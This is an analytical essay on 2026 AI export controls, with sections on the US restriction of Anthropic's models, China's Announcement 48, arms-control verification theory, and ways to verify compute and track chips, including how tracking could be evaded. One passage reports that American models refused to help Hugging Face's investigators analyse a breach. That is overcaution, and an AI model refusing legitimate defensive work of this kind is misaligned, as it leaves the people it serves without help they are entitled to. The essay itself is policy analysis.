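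Anthropic considered the response disproportionate. It called the jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but its argument is serious. Nobody has built a chatbot that resists every jailbreak, so a rule that tolerated none would amount to a ban. The government may have had a worse flaw in mind than Anthropic admitted, but outsiders can't tell because the government published no evidence.

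The directive led Anthropic to add new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, but a worldwide shutdown may not have been necessary to achieve this. The company's technical staff were meeting officials by the following Monday, and they might have been just as willing to meet if officials had only threatened an order.

The controls could also give defenders time. Before June, the administration had wanted American companies and agencies to use advanced models to fix as many software flaws as possible before adversaries acquired similar tools. This is a good argument for Project Glasswing but a much weaker one for the directive, because the shutdown took both models away from defenders too. Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind America's. For a defender who relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the 19 days without them used up 8% to 21% of that lead.

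Ferren would rather give the tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious actors get them too. That approach depends on the tools helping defence more than attack. They may do so for a large software company that can scan its own code and release a fix the same week. But a hospital with old equipment may not install the fix for months, and in that time an attacker can study it to find the flaw. A staged release that begins with the makers of widely used software handles this problem better than a public launch or a general ban.

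A column in Business Standard also raises the possibility that the administration disliked Anthropic and was using the directive to strong-arm it. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. Foreign governments could therefore see at least three possible motives for the directive: security, advantage over China and a domestic quarrel.

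### Allies and their plans for independence

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other leaders at the G7 summit in June that the export ban showed the danger of relying on American models. His remark is good evidence that the ban damaged trust among allies, because he named it as his reason and spoke within days of it. An ally can share this fear without suspecting the United States of hostile intentions, because its hospitals and banks could lose a service over an argument between Washington and a Californian company.

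Two European projects could reduce that dependence. The European Commission announced a European Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes an open-source strategy and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The act is meant to increase Europe's capacity to build the infrastructure that frontier AI needs. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI argues that the June order and directive encourage an even greater push for such independence.

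The word "greater" matters because Europe was already pushing before the directive. The Commission had promised a cloud and AI law in April 2025, fourteen months earlier. The British companies announced their project so close to the directive that they had almost certainly been negotiating for some time. Other regional projects also predate the directive. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026. Falcon, the model from the United Arab Emirates that Kapoor and Narayanan used in their cost estimate, dates from 2023.

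The directive therefore did not start the search for alternatives, though it probably made funding them easier to justify. A better test of its effect will be whether governments spend more on their own models than planned or move contracts away from American suppliers. These projects also probably do not make the race at the frontier more dangerous, because Bostrom's worry was about additional competitors close to the front, and Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, has recently fallen much further behind the leaders.

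### Open-weight models as insurance

Most governments and companies cannot afford to train a frontier model, but they can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where neither its developer nor a foreign government can switch it off. RUSI expects the American measures to make some countries rely more on open-weight models, even if these are months behind the best closed ones.

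Many of the models they might choose are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. An American restriction intended partly to keep capabilities from China could therefore win customers for Chinese developers. Qwen's popularity does not prove that this has happened, because low prices and free downloads had made Chinese models popular well before June.

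After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's investigators turned to a Chinese model because American models had refused to help. Investigating an attack involves reading malicious code and working out how it exploited a weakness. Such requests are hard for an automatic filter to distinguish from preparations for an attack. Critics had already complained in June that Fable 5 refused cybersecurity questions.

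Hugging Face's problem came from the safeguards that developers build into their models, not from the export directive. These safeguards limited the victim of an attack when it most needed help. Investigators can also run an open-weight model without sending sensitive evidence to another company. But developers can fix much of this without dropping their safeguards, for example by verifying security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted model. OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes of this kind. The case supports giving defenders quick access more than it supports leaving models unrestricted.

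### Beijing's fear of Mythos

On 8 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. The Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai attended. The participants considered limits on both closed and open models, including some not yet released, according to the report carried by The Straits Times. One person familiar with the talks said they included proposals to treat the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law and to restrict who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. The sources spoke anonymously and did not know whether the rules would take effect.

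Two of them also said officials were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. His company is a major supplier to the Chinese government, so he would gain from such a project. But his reaction also fits the security dilemma, since a model that finds flaws can help repair or exploit them.

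Limited access probably made the fear worse. Chinese defenders could use a widely available model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but if only selected organisations on the other side have it, China faces the risk of attack without that help. Project Glasswing was an act of restraint by Anthropic, but an official in Beijing could see it as an American weapon. This doesn't mean that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview to everyone, since criminals could have used it too. Officials would also have worried about a hostile state's best hacking tool whatever the release policy.

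China was gaining from openness at the same time. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a popular ranking for web programming, according to The Wire China (2026). On 17 July, at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Beijing needed a way to protect its most valuable technology without losing the foreign users whom open models had attracted.

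### What Announcement 48 would control

China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology responded on 16 October with Announcement 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The government would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

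A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- **Computation.** Training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- **Size.** The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Rank.** The model is among the global top ten.

Core technology includes a model's weights, important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code and design, as well as methods for training it or running it faster.

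The three conditions would cover very different sets of models. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the compute threshold. The largest training run had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, exceeded 2 trillion parameters.

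A model can be so large and still stay below the compute threshold because of a design known as mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. One of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, but, as its name indicates, uses only about 95 billion at a time. With the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, it would reach the compute threshold after

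10^26 / (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens

or about 175 trillion. That is nearly twelve times what DeepSeek used to train V3. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token would get there after about 7 trillion. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often choose mixture-of-experts designs, so a rule based only on FLOP would miss most of their best work. The parameter threshold catches more of it, but a developer can avoid that threshold by building a slightly smaller model.

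The condition on rank is the hardest to apply. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but names none of them. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, training efficiency or even safety. A top ten moves with the frontier, so regulators don't have to keep revising it as they would a fixed number. But a developer cannot be certain before training whether the finished model will need a licence, and a modest model could need one because it is popular.

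Including safety among the rankings is especially odd. If the text is taken literally, a Chinese developer whose model came ninth in a worldwide safety test would need a licence that it might not otherwise need. Developers would then have a small reason to avoid such tests, just as critics say licensing gives them a reason to avoid finding danger. The effect may be slight, because outsiders can test any model they can download.

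Other entries depend on what the technology does. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes a proposed ban on AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people discover software vulnerabilities would require a licence. These entries are the closest to the fear of Mythos, and they could apply to a small model that meets none of the three conditions.

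The draft would separately ban the export of models offered as services and trained on China's "core data". It would require licences for those trained on "important data", a broader category of information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, one exception to the licence requirement covers models for which important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data used, if the developer meets several other conditions.

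### How the draft treats open models

The draft restricts openness less than these thresholds suggest. It does not cover technology that developers have already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promises future open-source releases automatic licences, which would let exports go ahead upon registration. The ministry also promises these licences for computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad and for joint research that uses foreign resources.

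Under China's proposal, foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, website or API. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) explains that installing the model on infrastructure overseas would count as an export, though a company that owned the infrastructure could get an automatic licence. The proposal mainly restricts who can obtain the technology. The American directive in June instead restricted use, stopping foreigners from sending questions to Fable 5 even though the weights never left Anthropic's control.

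The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the government had not adopted it by early December. On 1 December, the Korean law firm Yulchon, in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), still expected the authorities to determine the final scope. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published two days later, also treats the measures as a proposal.

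One part has been in force since 16 October. Exporters of any of the 40 technologies must register before a transfer, even if the transfer had begun earlier, and give the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The duty applies when they sell the technology abroad, license its use there or let a foreign owner take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. This is monitoring that prepares for licensing, because the ministry will learn which technologies companies are exporting before it decides which exports to stop. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that introduced such a temporary system.

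### A reason to release early

The draft rule does not cover technology that is already public, so a company with a nearly finished model above one of the thresholds could publish it now and avoid needing a licence. According to ChinaTalk, this creates an incentive to rush such releases before the rule is final. That would work against the rule's precautionary purpose, because rushing leaves less time for safety tests and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

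The automatic licences should weaken this incentive. A company gains little by hurrying to publish without a licence in December 2026 if it can get one automatically the following year. But the automatic licences are still only a promise. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies against treating them as exemptions already in force, and the ministry has not published all the details. A cautious company might still prefer to publish now rather than rely on an automatic licence it may receive next year.

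There are early reports of releases, though not of a rush. On 22 October, six days after the new system was announced, an account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The companies may have hurried, or they may have been about to release anyway. The broadcaster also had a reason to publicise the releases, since two quick approvals suggest that the system won't hold companies back.

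Developers can only bring forward the release of models that are nearly ready. Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and it can't respond to a ministry's draft by finishing one in a few weeks. Any rush is therefore likely to be short and to involve a few models. To show that a rush had happened, a critic would need evidence that after 16 October a developer shortened its tests or brought forward a release date.

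Washington avoided this problem by giving no warning, so nobody could rush to release Fable 5 before the directive. The lack of warning also caused a sudden loss of service for Anthropic's customers and the distrust that Carney voiced. A government could reduce both problems by announcing a rule in advance and applying it to any model whose training had begun by the date of the announcement.

### Did Beijing copy Washington?

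The order of events partly supports the view that it did. Announcement 48 came four months after the June directive, but several Chinese measures came before the directive.

| Date in 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations | The state planner orders Meta to undo its purchase of Manus |
| May | – | Legal experts discuss tiers of control for open-source AI |
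| Early June | The White House publishes its order on government previews | The government tightens its rules on overseas deals |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – |
| June to early July | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | The Commerce Ministry meets AI companies |
| 16 October | – | The ministries publish Announcement 48 |

Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the deal the following April. The registration duty in Announcement 48 now covers a change from Chinese to foreign control, which ChinaTalk regards as writing the Manus case into the rules. Moving to Singapore would no longer exempt a company from them. This part of the draft clearly stems from the Manus case and is unrelated to Fable 5.

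In a discussion in May, Chinese legal experts proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology should undergo a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models inside China or withhold them from the public. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion, which shows that people close to the authorities were considering limits on frontier models before the United States restricted any, though after Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview. Even the ministry's meetings may have begun before the directive, since Reuters dated them only to the month before 8 July.

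China's stated reasons were mostly about safety. The ministry warned that non-state actors could use AI-driven malicious code against sensitive systems, and it wanted to keep AI under human control. It denied targeting any particular country but referred to international practice. However, Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, who thinks the proposal "can be seen as a response" to Western demands for technological sovereignty. Those demands are a broader cause than the June directive.

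The safety reasons explain the draft's ban on exporting malicious-code technology, but not its entries on solar panels, which have no obvious connection to the risk of AI escaping human control. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant on China, observes that China has a growing edge in AI, solar power and biotechnology. China has also used the list in disputes with Washington before. In 2020 it added algorithms to the list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

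The Business Standard column, written before the draft appeared, took the reports from Beijing as a sign that the government's security concerns might be genuine. Cheap Chinese models had spread China's economic influence, which the government was unlikely to give up without a reason. That argument was sensible in July but is weaker now, because the draft lets foreigners keep using Chinese models and promises automatic licences for open releases. Beijing would therefore give up much less influence than the columnist expected.

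American rules did shape the draft in at least one respect. The draft's figure of 10^26 FLOP had appeared in the US executive order of 2023 and in the worldwide licensing plan of January 2025, which also controlled model weights. Both are much older than the June directive, and the licensing plan resembles Announcement 48 more closely. If Chinese officials copied American policy, they seem to have copied a plan that the United States had already dropped. They rejected the ban on foreign use, which had made the directive so disruptive.

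Without the directive, Beijing would probably still have introduced some control on advanced models. It had blocked the Manus sale, Chinese companies had more technology worth protecting as they approached the frontier, and officials already feared Mythos. The directive may have sped up work on the controls and made them easier to defend abroad, but the evidence does not support a larger role.

Even if China had copied the directive, that alone would not mean the directive had backfired. A Chinese rule that keeps malicious-code tools from criminals reduces a danger that also concerns the US government. Copying would do harm if it led Chinese developers to close their models to outside researchers or to release them before testing them properly. The draft has not ended cooperation, since the Shenzhen summit went ahead a month later.

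## When monitoring reassures rivals and when it threatens them

If the talks between Washington and Beijing ever led to a limit on AI, each government would want to check that the other was complying. Disarmament talks have often broken down over such checks. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this happens because inspectors see more than they came to inspect, so the access that shows a state is complying can also help an enemy attack it.

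### Open enough and safe enough

Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to arm, but they seldom reach such an agreement. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each expects the other to cheat in secret, is incomplete because an honest state could let inspectors look wherever they liked. They built a model to work out when an honest state would refuse such inspections.

In the model, state B could build a new weapon, and state A could respond by attacking or by arming too. Alternatively, they make a deal in which B stays unarmed and A gives it better terms in their other disputes. In each round B can cheat by investing in the weapon, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A sees the weapon if the investment succeeds, and otherwise detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B has no reason to cheat if

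[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is what A and B together save by avoiding arms and conflict, which is the most A can offer B for good behavior. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment. The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B expects to gain.

Suppose k = 1, S = 10 and G = 40. If an attempt to get the weapon has a 10% chance of succeeding in each round, A needs at least a 22% chance of detecting a failed attempt, and this minimum rises to 62.5% if the chance of success is 20%. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum the transparency requirement, and it rises steeply as arming gets faster.

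The security requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring, because inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Past some level of access, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose that in the example A reaches this level once it can detect 40% of failed attempts. A deal on the slower weapon can then work at any detection rate between 22% and 40%, but no level of monitoring works for the faster one.

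Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. B could open itself to monitoring until A was certain to notice any cheating, and cheating would then get B nothing it couldn't have had without a deal.

Sometimes a state can watch another well enough with satellites or spies that the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which needs no inspections. In an open deal, the monitored state cooperates with the monitoring.

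### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, note that most of the sites it obstructed were Saddam Hussein's palaces or belonged to the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took this obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

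The recordings are good evidence of Iraq's motive. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is less certain, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for a disarmed Iraq.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could catch any large violation. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore operated without inspections. But an aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, and only inspectors could have told which it was making. The Allies had inspected Germany closely after 1919, and both Britain and France thought the inspections had worked.

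But Britain would not accept inspections itself, because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to protect France from a German attack, and France would have stopped believing the promise if it had seen what the minister for the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain therefore wanted to hide this weakness from a friend as well as from possible enemies.

The Cold War allows a closer comparison, because the same two states failed and then succeeded in limiting the same missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed banning land-based intermediate-range missiles and allowing inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have learned about American stealth technology and radar.

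In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to a single production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Some cheating might still go undetected, but both sides judged the risk acceptable and signed the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, so the inspection plan was not the only thing that had changed. Still, the negotiators kept arguing about inspections after they had settled the limits, which suggests that inspections were a real obstacle.

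Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake in them, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Telling civilian uses from military ones

Satellites helped the superpowers agree to limit long-range missiles in the early 1970s, after a similar attempt had failed in 1964. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) give more weight to changes in Soviet rockets and launch sites than to satellites. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. A few years later its missiles were in silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch pads. American analysts could now tell the two apart, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

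Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and they come across more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

| | Low integration | High integration |
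|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors' access |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

The one agreement in the bottom right corner is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

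Nuclear technology can be inspected even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, though their worry was limited to nuclear secrets. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

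Anti-satellite weapons are a closer parallel to AI. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted the shuttle was a civilian craft but struggled to prove it. By 1984 satellites also guided ships and conventional weapons, so the Reagan administration rejected inspections as too revealing.

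Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same category, which they call the dead zone. This seems right for limits on military AI. A model's weights look the same whatever their purpose, and a new instruction may be enough to switch a model from repairing software to attacking it. By contrast, converting a merchant ship into a warship takes months in a dockyard. AI is also spreading through armies, banks and hospitals, so an inspector who examined a system closely enough to rule out one military use could learn about many others. But putting AI in this category is an extrapolation, because Vaynman and Volpe's analysis left out technologies that serve only as parts of weapons, such as microprocessors, and much military AI is used this way.

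This classification also depends on what an agreement limits. A cap on all very large training runs would not require anyone to tell civilian runs from military ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar great powers could similarly have banned every motor vehicle, civilian or military. Compliance would have been easy to check, but the economic loss would have been enormous. A cap on the largest training runs would affect far fewer people, although the losses could still be large.

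Under such a cap, AI would resemble warships more than drones. Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for months, which makes them easier to find than a small military program. Civilian and military uses would remain highly integrated, since the same data centre can serve a hospital and an army. States dealt with that problem for warships by spying or by restricting inspections. Spying would achieve less for AI, because satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

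For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behavior instead of capabilities. For example, states might agree not to attack hospital networks with AI, and watch for attacks. They would not need access to each other's models, but they could respond only after an attack had done damage.

### What a monitor of AI would learn

Monitoring AI could mean anything from counting chips to copying a model, and the risks to the monitored state differ accordingly.

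| What the monitor learns | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Choose targets for attack or sabotage |
| Size and timing of training runs | Judge how close the race is and whether to speed up |
| Training code and algorithms | Catch up without doing the research |
| Model weights | Use the finished model without paying to train it |
| Training data and users' requests | Obtain personal, commercial or government secrets |

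In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider model weights and algorithms much more sensitive than the locations of data centres. A thief can use a stolen model directly, whereas a location is useful mainly to someone planning an attack. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that risk. The comparison slightly understates the risk to data centres, because engineers build missile silos to survive an attack and data centres to run cheaply. But the ranking is sound, so a rule about how many chips a country has would be safer to monitor than a rule about what its models can do.

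The second row is harder to judge. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how decisive the race is and how close the competitors are. While it lasted, an agreement that restrained both sides would weaken the temptation to respond by racing.

### Proving compliance without showing the model

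Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into two parts. The first is to check that the computing a developer declares took place as described and followed the rules. The second is to check for undeclared computing, in known data centres or hidden ones. A cheat needs only one gap, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest check.

One technique for the first part is Confidential Computing, a security feature already in some AI chips. The developer and the verifier both examine a test program in advance. The developer then supplies an encrypted model, and the verifier supplies encrypted test questions. The chip decrypts them only for the approved program, runs the test and digitally signs the result. Like the sensor used on missiles leaving a factory, this limits what the verifier learns, which might be only whether the model passed. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't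 prepare the model for them.

The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. A rival state would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which would be hard for China when the chip is American.

The second part relies on compute accounting. Power meters and other sensors estimate how much work a data centre has done. The verifier repeats a sample of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and checks that the declared total explains the measurements. Small errors matter at this scale. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the verifier can account for 95% of the work. The remaining 5% is

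0.05 × 100,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost five times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, but only about a sixth of the 10^26 threshold. Accounting of this quality could be used to enforce a cap on the very largest training runs, but not a much lower cap.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simpler method that needs no access to code. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions produces only a small amount of text. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but limit how much data each group exchanges with the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

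The methods are at very different stages of development. The table combines assessments by Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) and Baker and colleagues (mid-2025).

| Method | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Ideally only the test result | Exist, but probably not secure against a state |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Ideally only a verdict | Need development; one version might take under two years to design and test |
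| Power meters and repeated runs | Little, if both sides trust the cluster used for checking | Need research and a trusted cluster |
| Restricted connections between chips | The layout of the data centre | Probably need only small changes to existing technology |
| Inspectors who count chips | The site and its equipment | Possible now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff choose to reveal | Possible now, with uncertain results |
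| National intelligence | Whatever spies can find | In use, with uncertain results |

Most of the methods that protect secrets best need years of work. Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But in Coe and Vaynman's terms, more access increases transparency and reduces security. A government that wanted an agreement next year could probably verify where most chips were, but might have to reveal more than it liked to prove what they were doing.

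A third party could ease the problem by inspecting both sides and reporting only whether each had complied. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other's spies had not infiltrated it the way the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

### Tracking exported chips

Location tracking should be one of the easier cases, because a chip's location is among the least sensitive facts a monitor could learn. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

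In the most discussed method, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 km. Mainland China is nearly twice that far from Kuala Lumpur, so a fast reply to a server there would show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not moved to China. A slow reply proves less, because a busy network also causes delays. A smuggler could still cheat by extracting the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main weakness.

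TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's internet regulator asked Nvidia in July 2025 whether tracking features could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for the United States into secure systems, and that Nvidia denied it. No American law required tracking at the time, and Nvidia did not present its own location software until December. The proposal to track chips was therefore enough to raise the suspicion, or at least to give Beijing a reason to voice it.

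It is hard to tell how much the tracking proposal affected sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. Washington had only just relented on its own licence requirement, so a Chinese company had reason to avoid the chip even if it didn't fear a backdoor. Beijing also wanted customers for Chinese chips. Its later advice to hold off buying the H200 fits both that aim and fear of a backdoor, so the proposal's effect on sales of that chip is unclear too.

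American companies raised different objections. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia hasn't confirmed Foster's account.

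Nvidia has since shown that tracking chips' locations works on a large scale with willing customers, though not that it would stop a determined smuggler. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

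The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law in early December. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last senator whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

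A version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would also accept "periodic" on-site inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move its chips back before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the point applies to any inspection.

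Opponents also expect tracking to drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues that the new rules would encourage buyers to choose Chinese chips. He thinks strict rules on satellites once encouraged foreign manufacturers to do without American parts in the same way. He cites Huawei's AI chip shipments in China, which rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. That growth came before any tracking requirement, so it is better evidence about the export bans than about tracking.

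### Monitoring by agreement and monitoring by the seller

The same delay measurement could also verify a treaty in which the United States and China might each agree to let the other check where its chips were. Both could inspect the hardware in advance and jointly run the servers that measured the delays. Each would learn as much as it revealed and could withdraw if the other misused the access. Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to reassure rivals under these conditions.

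A buyer of tracked American chips has few of these protections. In the version of the software TRT World describes, the chip communicates with Nvidia's servers. The buyer learns nothing about data centres in the United States and may be unable to confirm that the software does only what the seller claims. A Chinese official could worry about this without evidence of a backdoor, just as Saddam could worry about inspectors without knowing which ones worked for the CIA.

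One-sided tracking can still enforce a denial of chips, since a check on chips in Malaysia doesn't depend on Beijing's consent. It might even allow looser controls elsewhere, because a government that can verify how exported chips are used has less need to ban sales to whole countries, as Baker and colleagues point out. But success against smugglers would not make China more willing to accept monitoring under a treaty, and could make it less willing if it came to see all such tools as American surveillance.

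That would become more likely if tracking developed into control. The Chip Security Act would only reveal where chips are. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced processor to verify a licence before it could start. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a foreign data centre by refusing to renew them, which is close to what the Chinese regulator feared in 2025. Baker and colleagues recommend that tools able to enforce rules as well as verify compliance require several parties to approve any action. China could be one of those parties under a treaty, but Washington would decide for chips sold under an American licensing law.

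## Whether restraint at home speeds up the race

Restrictions on a country's own developers meet a different objection from restrictions on a rival's chips. Critics of American AI laws argue that if America slows itself down, China will jump ahead and win. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once summarized this argument for ChinaTalk and called it "absolutely correct", but in September 2026 he urged the whole industry to slow down.

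The objection runs together three claims:

- A leader that restrains itself loses its lead.
- Its rivals respond by speeding up.
- The total risk rises.

A competitor that takes more care can lose ground without its rival taking less care or the risk of disaster rising. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, if one of two evenly matched enemies in a highly decisive race raises its safety level from 0.11 to 0.31, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 23%. But its rival's best reply is to raise its own safety level too, to about 0.25, and the risk of disaster falls from 89% to 74%. The rival can take more care because it no longer has to sacrifice as much safety to win.

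### How long a halted leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries during a period of very fast AI progress. The period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the beginning to the end. The follower starts six months behind and advances both through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already worked out.

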